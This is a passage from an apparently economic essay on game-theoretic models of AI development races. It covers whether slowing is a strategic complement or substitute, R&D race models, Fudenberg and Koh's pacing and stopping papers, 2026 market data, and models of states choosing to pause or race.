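If both developers slow, some customers will postpone their purchases until better models arrive. The more customers wait, the less revenue a joint slowdown loses, and the closer the market comes to the fixed prize in the top row. But if customers spend the money on something else, and a single frontier developer would have been enough to attract them, slowing is a strategic substitute, because a developer whose rival has stopped can collect most of the growth by itself. Price competition also makes slowing more of a substitute. If two racers cut their prices to win customers from each other, M2 falls, which lowers the cross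 effect.

Customers, staff and computing power may also move from a developer that slows to one that continues. If this raises T and lowers S by the same amount, racing becomes more tempting but the cross effect stays the same. The sign can change only if the racer gains more or less than the slower developer loses. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes two feedback loops that would create value for the racer. More users supply data that improves the next model, and a better in-house model speeds up the laboratory's own research. If a lone racer gains more from these loops than the slower developer loses, M1 rises and slowing becomes more of a substitute. If many of the customers who leave stop using AI or go to a third supplier, M1 falls, which favours complementarity.

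Choi and colleagues also model when firms release a product. Two firms each choose between releasing in the first period, without knowing whether their technology is safe, and running private tests until the second. An early release wins a larger market share. It also reveals publicly whether the product is safe, and because the two technologies are similar, the rival learns something about its own. If a firm can learn more from private tests than from its rival's release, early release by the rival strengthens its incentive to release early too. The game can then have several equilibria, including one in which both firms release early only because they fear missing out. If private tests are poor, a firm may prefer to let its rival take the risk and learn from the result. Judged by their joint profit, the firms release too early when the technology is less likely to be unsafe and too late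 as that probability rises, until it is high enough that waiting is best for both. Firms in the model can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, so the model suits ordinary failures better than an irreversible catastrophe.

### How research spending responds to rivals

Two well-known models of research races reach opposite conclusions about how a firm's investment changes when it faces more rivals. In both, several firms seek the same innovation, the first to find it takes the whole prize, and spending more raises a firm's chance of discovery at any given moment. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, concluded that each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model, found that each firm invests more.

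The difference lies in when firms pay. In Loury's model a firm pays for its research once, at the start. In Lee and Wilde's it pays continuously until somebody wins. Let V be the prize, x the firm's spending, h the rate at which that spending produces discoveries, a the combined rate of its rivals and r the interest rate. Apart from fixed costs, the firm's expected profit is

Vh/(a + h + r) − x in Loury's model and

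(Vh − x)/(a + h + r) in Lee and Wilde's.

Faster rivals reduce the firm's chance of winning in both models. In Loury's model, the firm spends its money at the start, so a lower chance of winning usually makes further investment less worthwhile. It invests more in response to faster rivals only if h is greater than a + r, meaning it is faster than all its rivals combined by more than r. Equal firms never satisfy that condition. In Lee and Wilde's model, faster rivals also end the race sooner, so the firm would pay for extra effort over a shorter time. It also has less to lose by finishing sooner, because staying in the race is worth less.

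The next table applies both formulas to a prize of 100, an interest rate of 10 per cent and a research cost of 50h², which the firm pays either once or every year.

| Rival's discovery rate per year | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm's best rate if it pays once | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Firm's best rate if it pays every year | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Slowing, like speeding up, is therefore a strategic complement when costs are continuing. It is a strategic substitute when costs are up-front, except for a firm that is well ahead.

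Lee and Wilde's result also depends on the loser getting little. In Doraszelski's *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2008), the loser can earn something by imitating the winner. Research efforts are complements if imitation is worth less than still being in the race, and substitutes if it is worth more. In his example, each firm's effort falls from 0.167 when the winner takes everything to 0.073 when the loser can copy the innovation immediately at no cost. If AI laboratories can cheaply reproduce one another's advances, each has a reason to wait for the others, and a slowdown at one laboratory weakens that reason for the rest.

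Anthropic's accounts suggest that its computing costs resemble Loury's up-front payment. The company published its IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that it has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, mainly for computing power. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential version of the prospectus, that Anthropic must pay about 80 per cent of at least $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

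Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic uses one pool of computing power for both research and customers, and customers want more than it can supply. Each month of research therefore means lost sales, even on chips it has already paid for, which is the kind of continuing cost Lee and Wilde describe. So Loury's assumption fits the decision to buy data centres, while Lee and Wilde's fits the decision about how hard to use them for research. A pause of a few months is a decision about use, so complementarity is more likely.

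Scarce computing capacity is a further reason to expect strategic complements. A laboratory that stops training a new model can sell the spare computing power, and customers will pay more for it if no rival is about to offer them something better. The sales therefore add more to R, the payoff when both laboratories slow down, than to S, the payoff from slowing down alone. The argument would weaken if both laboratories released enough capacity to push prices down.

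Neither model fits AI perfectly, because both assume a single finish line and no accumulated progress. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that past research has no effect on the chance of discovery in Loury's or Lee and Wilde's model, so no firm can pull ahead. When leads accumulate, a follower won't compete unless it can jump past the leader, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. A follower that can't jump ahead would slow because the leader is racing and speed up again if the leader stopped, so for that follower slowing is a strategic substitute.

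### Speed, safety and the number of firms

The models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde leave out danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) include it in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everybody. Spending more on safety therefore delays the firm's arrival at AGI.

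Splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms leads each firm to devote a larger part of its share to speed. This raises both total speed and the risk of doom if somebody reaches AGI.

The three economists also find a critical market size. With fewer firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it, but with more, the expected value is negative and the firms race anyway. In UChicago Harris (2026), the university's own account of the research, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. For the same reason, racing was the best response to a racing rival in the LessWrong essay's model, even at a 20 per cent risk, where racing alone was worse than a joint slowdown. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the same logic in a model of timing, where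 the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom only when the number of firms is above the critical size. Below that size, firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk, so a limit on computing power could increase it. Consolidation, commitment devices and a cautious publicly funded entrant can help in some circumstances.

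The most important result for complementarity is that, according to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down too if one firm can credibly commit to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously. Speeds in the model are strategic complements, at least where that result applies.

A much simpler race between two firms shows how this can happen. Each firm has one unit of resources and spends a fraction s of it on speed. Its yearly rate of reaching AGI is also s. If it gets there first, the risk of doom is 10 per cent times s. As in the earlier examples, winning is worth 1 and doom is a loss of 9. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

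| Fraction the rival spends on speed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best fraction to spend on speed | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The firms settle at about 0.48 each, while a firm with no rival would choose 0.23. Part of the reason, as in Lee and Wilde, is that a fast rival may end the race soon, so a firm gains little by being patient. The other part is that a fast rival is also careless, and a firm that gets to AGI first prevents the rival's more dangerous system from being first. This second motive depends on the assumption that only the first AGI matters.

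Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, drops that assumption. Every player ends up with a product, they divide the prize according to a ratio-form contest function, and the least restrained player alone determines the risk of catastrophe. A player that is more restrained than some rival can relax its restraint without adding to the risk, so it does. So in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restraint, and only the preferences of the most reckless player determine which levels are possible. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to abandon all restraint, but more cautious equilibria may also exist.

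With two equal players and two levels of restraint, the cross effect is R − P, as in the LessWrong essay's model. Slowing is therefore a strategic complement whenever restraint by both players reduces the danger. But if a small advantage in strength wins nearly the whole prize, the players choose no restraint, even if they fear catastrophe far more than they value victory.

Polborn's 2025 paper and the joint 2026 paper disagree about how the number of firms affects the danger. In the earlier paper, the danger is greatest with two competitors, because with more, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins. By its formula, this is true as long as the prize is worth less than avoiding the catastrophe; if the prize is worth more, three competitors can be more reckless than two. The only drawback of restraint in that model is lost competitive strength. In the later paper, firms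 draw on a limited pool of resources, and splitting it among more firms moves more of it from safety to speed. The earlier model is closer to AI if safety is mainly a matter of holding a system back, and the later one is closer if it is mainly a matter of paying for research, though testing a model for another three months involves both.

### The market in late 2026

The asymmetry between leader and laggard matters only if one company has a clear lead. Ramp, a business payments company, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that 34.4 per cent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was catching up again in Ramp's data by August.

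These figures differ from market shares because a company that pays both suppliers counts for both, the index ignores how much each company spends, and most of Ramp's customers are American. Still, they don't suggest that there is an odds-on favourite. If the two laboratories split the whole market in the ratio of those April figures, the logistic example would give a cross effect of less than 0.01. Once Google and the other competitors are included, the calculation for four equal developers is probably the better guide, and in that calculation slowing is a mild strategic substitute for every developer.

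Customers also seem willing to switch. Ramp's economist wrote in the spring that "newcomers can disrupt market leaders in a matter of months", according to The Decoder, which also reported growing use of cheap services built on open models. When switching is easy, a laboratory loses more by slowing alone and gains more by racing alone, but this doesn't determine the sign of the cross effect. Easy switching also suggests that followers are close enough behind the leaders to win their customers, though sales depend on price and reliability as well as capability. Both the easy switching and the close race may not last. Choi and colleagues expect switching to become harder as AI agents learn their users' habits, and if a laboratory used its own models to pull away from the rest, the near-tie would become a contest between a favourite and underdogs.

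The market is certainly growing. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which appears to use Ramp's data, shows that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, against $1.16 billion a year earlier. Customers from the previous year were spending about nine times as much in September, even after allowing for those who had left. A developer that loses such customers during a pause also loses any future growth in their spending. But Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending among Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65 per cent in October, and warned that assumptions of rapid growth were starting to break down.

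These figures don't show how much of the growth depends on new frontier models and how much on businesses learning to use existing ones. If one racing laboratory could keep the whole market growing, slowing would be a strategic substitute. Scarce computing power makes that less likely for now. Anthropic cannot serve all the customers it already has, so a laboratory racing alone would struggle to serve its rival's customers too.

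## What happens when developers can watch and answer each other

In most of the models so far, each developer chooses once, without seeing what its rival does. Real laboratories can change their speed every month, after looking at each other's products, hiring and data centres. A laboratory that slows can hope its rival will notice and slow too, and one that races has to expect a response. Fudenberg and Koh model this situation in two 2026 papers, in which two firms compete for profit and face a common risk of disaster.

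### Pacing along a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capabilities are safe up to a threshold that depends on things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and full speed. If the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The further above the threshold that firm is, the higher the rate of disaster can be. The other firm's capability doesn't affect the danger. "Pacing" means advancing along the threshold at speed g, which is safe.

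As before, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at the proportional rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, profits grow at the rate α − β if both firms race and g(α − β) if both pace.

The rate of disaster can change as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as it has under the changing rate.

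A firm that races gains capability faster than one that paces, by 1 − g. How much that is worth depends on the rival:

- If the rival copies whatever the firm does, racing raises profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). Both firms prefer to pace together if the effective hazard is above this number.
- If the rival races regardless, racing raises the firm's profit growth by (1 − g)α. Slowing alone pays only if the effective hazard is above this higher number, and only for a firm that is ahead. If a firm that is level or behind slows, its rival takes the frontier just as far above the threshold, so the danger is the same.

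Fudenberg and Koh look mainly at equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the threshold, and is a best response in every possible position, including positions the firms never reach. Their worked example uses α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and a discount rate of r = 3.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; tied firms on the threshold cannot keep pacing |
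| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; racing in every position is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle band, slowing benefits a firm only if its rival reciprocates. The band's width is (1 − g)β, so it grows with β, the harm that a rival's progress does. If β rises from 1 to 1.5 in the example, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25 and the upper one stays at 1. A higher β makes a joint race less profitable, so slowing together becomes attractive at a lower level of danger. The upper cutoff doesn't change because a rival that races regardless does the same proportional harm whether or not the firm slows.

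With an effective hazard of 0.9, the example is in the middle band. The last column below shows a firm's total discounted profit divided by its current rate of profit, which equals 1/(3 − net growth rate).

| | Profit growth | Effective hazard | Net growth | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pace | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.345 |
| A distant leader paces while its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

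Fudenberg and Koh start with a leader on the threshold, at a capability of 0.20, and a follower at 0.10. The leader paces and the follower races, so they draw level after 0.2 units of time. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and its payoff from having slowed down is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. If the follower instead starts pacing when they draw level, the leader's payoff from slowing down is about 0.370.

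In both cases, the follower races at full speed while the leader holds back. An observer at that stage would conclude that the leader's restraint had failed, even if the two firms were moving toward a lasting joint slowdown. A rival's first reaction is therefore poor evidence of whether it will reciprocate.

Whether pacing is possible also depends on where the firms start. Tied firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but if they start more than a certain distance above it, they race forever. This is because their existing systems would remain dangerous during a pause, and a long wait would give up too much growth.

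Faster safety progress, higher danger and more patient firms all favour pacing, but faster safety progress may not be enough to rule out racing. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 above the threshold, racing would stop being an equilibrium once g exceeded 0.55. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also keeps the racers closer to the threshold, so racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

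### Hidden models and late responses

Suppose two tied firms on the threshold had to make one permanent choice between pacing and racing. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the payoffs would be R = 0.400, S = 0.256, T = 0.417 and P = 0.345. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a small positive cross effect of 0.07. Each firm would race, although both would be better off if both paced.

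If the firms can see each other, they can instead follow a grim trigger strategy, in which each paces as long as its rival has paced and races forever once it hasn't. If one firm starts racing, its rival immediately does the same, so the first firm earns 0.345 instead of 0.417, less than the 0.400 it would earn by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, two firms that start level on the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each prefers joint pacing to a joint race. The payoffs from moving alone, S and T, no longer affect whether the firms can sustain pacing.

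This relies on each firm seeing the other's progress immediately, but laboratories work on new models for months before releasing them. Another version of the paper's model adds a fixed lag before a firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival, earns money and creates danger, so a firm can build a lead in secret. The table shows the value of racing in secret in the same example.

| Lag before the rival sees anything | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1 | Never sees |
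| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of secretly racing | 0.345 | 0.377 | 0.395 | 0.400 | 0.410 | 0.417 |

Pacing is worth 0.400, so the agreement holds only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 in arbitrary units of time. With a lag of 0.61, by the time the rival's response reaches the market, the profit of a firm that cheats in secret is 84 per cent higher than it would have been under pacing.

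The lag matters only in the middle band. Below the lower cutoff, even a very short lag does not make pacing possible, and from the upper cutoff onwards pacing is an equilibrium whatever the lag. High danger doesn't guarantee pacing, though. Two tied firms that expect each other to race can also race in equilibrium at every lag and level of danger, because neither can make the world safer by slowing alone. This result uses a weaker kind of equilibrium, which doesn't require best responses in positions that are never reached.

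Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. They probably understate the case for doing so, because they model unreleased systems as harmless. If a system could cause a disaster during development or internal use, secrecy would hide that danger as well as the firm's lead.

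### Reciprocity without complementarity

In the example above, the threat of a future race turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. The same can happen even when slowing is a strategic substitute in every single period. Take prisoner's dilemma B from earlier, with R = 5, S = 2, T = 9 and P = 4, where the cross effect is −2. Suppose that two developers play it every month and give each month 90 per cent of the weight of the month before. Each developer either follows a grim trigger or always races. Their average monthly payoffs are:

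| | Rival follows a grim trigger | Rival always races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer follows a grim trigger | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Developer always races | 4.5 | 4.0 |

This is a stag hunt, with a cross effect of +0.7. In general, if δ is the weight on each month relative to the one before, the cross effect between these two policies is

(1 − δ)(R + P − S − T) + δ(R − P).

The first term is the one-month cross effect, which matters less as developers become more patient. The second is the preference for a joint slowdown over a joint race. So two patient developers who both have this preference can behave as if slowing were a strategic complement, whatever the sign of the one-month cross effect.

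Reciprocity and complementarity lead to different predictions when a rival slows for a non-strategic reason, such as a failed training run. If slowing is a complement within the month, the accident strengthens the other developer's reason to slow. In dilemma B, the accident weakens that reason because the developer's immediate loss from slowing rises from 2 to 4, so it slows only if it still fears retaliation later.

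Reciprocity also breaks down more easily. In dilemma B, the grim trigger works only if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.8. If there were a 15 per cent chance each month that the race would end before anyone could retaliate, δ would in effect fall from 0.9 to 0.765, and both developers would race. The threat of later punishment does little to deter a developer that expects the next system to decide the race.

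The threat to retaliate by racing must also be credible. In a prisoner's dilemma it is, because each developer wants to race once the other does. In chicken, a developer would rather slow than race against a racing rival, so its threat is much weaker. This is why Fudenberg and Koh's result for the grim trigger holds only up to a certain level of hazard. Above that level, a leader that has promised to retaliate might prefer to slow down.

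Payoffs over a whole race can differ from those in one round even when nobody retaliates. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the payoffs in one round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is deadlock with a cross effect of zero. Over the whole race, two players who always choose the safe action can each expect 59, while two who always choose the unsafe action can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a private disaster. Once the accumulated risk exceeds about 13 per cent, both would do better if both played safe, although the unsafe action still has the higher payoff in every round. An analyst who looked only at a single quarter's profits could therefore mistake a social dilemma for a race that benefits everyone.

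The distinction matters for global games because the uniqueness results described earlier apply to games in which each player chooses once. A repeated game with reciprocity usually has many equilibria, and in dilemma B one of them is that everybody always races. Showing that developers would reciprocate is therefore not enough to predict the danger level at which they would switch.

### When stopping is permanent

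In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race that contains a stag hunt from the start, so no threat of punishment is necessary. Both firms advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Fudenberg and Koh justify this in an August revision by the cost of rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organisation. In their model, danger comes from advancing the frontier, not from using existing systems, so it lasts only as long as either firm keeps advancing.

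A firm deciding whether to continue compares the proportional return to progress, which is the percentage by which a little more progress raises its profit, with the rate of disaster. Proportions are the right measure because a disaster destroys all of the firm's profit, however large that profit is.

The paper assumes that a rival's progress never lowers this proportional return. With the profit function exp(αA − βB), the return is always α, so the assumption barely holds. If firms compete for market share on a logistic curve, a rival's progress raises the return, because a firm with a smaller share has proportionally more to gain. This is true even of the laggard in the earlier logistic example, although slowing was a strategic substitute for that firm when measured in market share.

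When the disaster rate is above the proportional return, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If the rival has stopped, further progress adds less than the danger takes away. If the rival will never stop, the danger remains whatever the firm does, so stopping only gives up growth.

In one of the paper's examples, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the disaster rate is 1. If the unit of time is a year, the payoffs in years of current profit are:

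| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm stops now | 10 | 0.7 |
| Firm never stops | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The cross effect is about +8.8. A firm whose rival has stopped wants to stop in its own interest, so punishment plays no role here.

### Why observation limits the race

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race cannot go beyond a ceiling in any equilibrium. The ceiling is the first point at which the disaster rate is at least as high as the proportional return for two firms that are level. At that point, a firm whose rival has just stopped will stop too. Each firm can foresee this, so it knows it can end the danger for both by stopping. Continuing would be worse, even if its rival's technology did not advance. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will see it stop.

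There is also a floor, the point where a monopolist would stop, because under the assumption about proportional returns a firm with a rival has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist. Within these bounds, the firms stop either at different times or together at the ceiling.

The gap between the two depends on how strongly market shares respond to a lead. In another of the paper's examples, the prize itself grows by 30 per cent per unit of a firm's own progress, and the disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. Solving the paper's equations gives:

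| Sensitivity of market shares to a lead | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Ceiling | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

A more sensitive market raises the ceiling because evenly matched firms have more to gain from a small lead. As sensitivity increases, the floor rises and then falls, because in a very sensitive market a firm far ahead already has nearly all the customers.

If profits are exp(αA − βB) and the disaster rate starts below α and rises with progress, the floor and ceiling coincide, so there is a single stopping point. Global games also predict a single point, but it is a different one, and it depends on private signals, which nobody has here. In the earlier diagram for strategic complements, private signals led two developers to switch at a danger of 4.5, the middle of the stag-hunt range. If one developer could stop visibly and permanently, the other would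 follow once danger reached 3, the bottom of the range. Observation can therefore make a slowdown start earlier, as long as both developers prefer joint restraint.

### The wish to stop second

If news of a stop arrives late, the technology of the firm that stops first doesn't advance while its rival keeps winning customers and creating danger. Each firm would therefore like the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh model the delay as random and find that racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is long enough. In the example with payoffs of 10, 1.7, 1.2 and 0.7, the average delay must be more than 15 years.

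With shorter delays in that example, the firms always stop eventually, but they may hold out for a while in what economists call a war of attrition. Suppose news takes a month on average. A firm that stops first can expect 9.1, while one that races until it hears that its rival has stopped can expect 9.6, a difference of about half a year's profit. But if both firms wait an extra month, each loses about 0.6, which is more than the advantage of stopping second. Neither firm therefore has reason to hold out for long, and the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

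### Trust, and why more transparency can hurt

A rival might also never stop, however great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy" and assume that each firm puts some probability on its rival being rational. The July version of *Racing to Ruin* calls this trust, and the August version calls it perceived rationality. With an average delay of two years and the other numbers as before, there are three zones:

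| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibrium outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 9% | No firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or never stop |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms rarely race forever |

In the middle zone, a firm will stop at an agreed moment along with its rival, but won't stop first and hope that the rival follows. In the top zone, it will stop first if it thinks its rival is otherwise likely to keep racing. If each firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 per cent.

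These thresholds are low because the disaster rate in the example is so high that a joint race is worth very little. If the rate were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm would need to be about 38 per cent sure that its rival would follow before stopping first.

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by racing on until its rival has demonstrably stopped, which undermines an agreement to stop together. In the example, suppose each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. An immediate joint stop is then possible if the average delay in news is longer than about 2.3 years. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it is shorter than about seven months, firms become willing to stop first.

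In this example, better monitoring does this damage only when each firm thinks there is a roughly 7 to 12 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If they trust each other more than that, one firm will already stop first by the time verification becomes tempting. The result is therefore a weak argument against transparency in general, but a better one against small improvements in monitoring between rivals that barely trust each other.

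### What two firms and a known danger leave out

Retaliation is simplest with two firms. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) note in *Sustaining Cooperation* that the threat of punishment or exclusion works well in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately, while members of large groups know less about what others have done. If one of five laboratories secretly speeds up, a grim trigger also punishes the four innocent ones. Trust is also harder with more firms because one laboratory that never stops is enough for the danger to remain, as under the weakest-link rule. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms only if every stop is visible immediately and every firm is known to be rational.

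The firms in both models also agree on how dangerous each level of capability is. If two laboratories set the safety threshold at different levels, one might believe it was pacing while the other believed its rival was racing, and a grim trigger would then start a race that neither wanted. Neither model is a global game, because the firms have no private estimates of the danger.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety progresses at a fixed speed, so a firm cannot use a pause to move the threshold, and it learns nothing from racing that makes later systems safer. The paper also assumes that firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms cared about the wider harm.

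Both models assume that only the most advanced firm creates danger. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that the result could differ if a close follower were nearly as dangerous as the leader. One firm's exit would then make the race safer for the other, which might encourage it to race longer. Slowing could become a strategic substitute in that case, as it did in the static models when a second racer added a lot of danger.

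Most slowdowns that laboratories discuss are pauses, which they could end at any time. If firms in *Racing to Ruin* could resume development after stopping, the ceiling would no longer apply. Threats to resume could keep firms racing past the ceiling, but could also support an agreement to stop earlier.

The model changes again if the danger remains after both firms stop, for example because their existing systems could still cause a disaster. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the danger. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm in this position keeps developing only if its proportional return exceeds the growth in the disaster rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the disaster rate. Suppose that the discount rate is 10 per cent a year and that another year of development would add one percentage point to the yearly disaster rate. If the disaster rate is already 2 per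 cent, the firm stops if its return is below 8.3 per cent. If the disaster rate is already 30 per cent, that threshold falls to 2.5 per cent. A firm with a 5 per cent return would therefore stop at the lower disaster rate but continue at the higher one, because it has less to lose when disaster is already likely.

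## When governments are the players or set the rules

Governments can compete in the AI race by directing national projects against a foreign rival's, and they can set rules for the firms they control. These roles are connected because a government that slows its own firms also slows its country in that race.

### A model of two states with four outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, most of them at KU Leuven, asks when it is in a state's own interest to pause work on superintelligence. Its model has five quantities:

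| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Δ | The leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size (0 means parity) |
| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 to 1: a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W |
| C | What both states lose if the winner loses control of its system, on the same scale |
| σ | Technological uncertainty: the higher it is, the less a lead counts |
| s | The chance that the winner's system stays under control: 1 if the winner paused, 0.85 if it raced |

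In this model, a state that pauses slows down but stays in the race. If both states pause, one still wins eventually, and does so safely. Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect as an extra lead of 1 − s, or 0.15. When the two states are level and σ = 0.1, that raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

Depending on these quantities, there are four possible results. Both states race ("preemption"), both pause ("safe harmony"), either of those outcomes is stable ("trust", which is the stag hunt), or the leader pauses while the laggard races ("subversion"). The paper plots the boundaries between them as curves. Putting numbers into its formulas gives these values of C for two equally capable states:

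| W | σ | Only a joint race is stable | Both outcomes are stable | Only a joint pause is stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a joint pause can hold once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but no state would pause alone until losing control was almost nine times as bad.

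Those two numbers differ because pausing alone achieves little. If the rival has paused, pausing too removes a 12.3 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the rival is racing, pausing lowers the risk only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, because the rival will probably win. At parity, this makes slowing a strategic complement at every positive value of C. With W = 1, pausing is the best response at any C once σ is above about 0.5, so in practice the states would then be playing harmony. This range includes the values of σ above about 0.92 at which the formulas alone would allow chicken to replace the stag hunt at parity.

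As a global game requires, the model also has dominance regions at both ends, where a state's best action doesn't depend on what its rival does. If each state had its own slightly inaccurate estimate of C, we could find the point at which it switches actions by treating the rival's two actions as equally likely. In the first row of the table, that point would be about 2.9.

When one state is ahead, the range with two stable outcomes shrinks. It closes once the lead exceeds (1 − s) + σ·ln s, which is about 0.13 when σ = 0.1. With W = 1:

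| Lead (Δ) | Joint race | Joint race or joint pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Joint pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.05 | below 2.2 | 2.2 to 6.4 | never | above 6.4 |
| 0.10 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.15 | below 2.6 | never | 2.6 to 3.2 | above 3.2 |
| 0.30 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

A clear lead thus makes the outcome predictable without any private signals, but the two states don't start pausing at the same point. With a lead of 0.15, the leader pauses once C, the severity of a catastrophe, reaches 2.6, and the laggard once it reaches 3.2. Whether a lead helps therefore depends on C. If C is 5, a joint pause is certain with a lead of 0.15, but at parity it depends on trust. If C is 2, a joint pause is possible at parity but impossible with that lead.

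The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Roussel and colleagues assume the 15 per cent risk, basing it on surveys in which, for example, 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. None of the survey figures they cite measures how much riskier racing is than pausing, which is the input the model requires.

In addition, s sets both the risk of racing and the speed gained by it. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, the range with two stable outcomes at parity would run from 2.9 to 5.2. With a 30 per cent risk, it would run from 0.6 to about 21. A state would be less willing to pause alone in the more dangerous race, but only because the model assumes that extra risk brings extra speed.

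### RAND's model and the years before AGI

In RAND's model, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The first mover gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one-half, and otherwise each has an even chance. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. The payoffs are:

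R = (A + B)/2

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = (A + B)/2 − c

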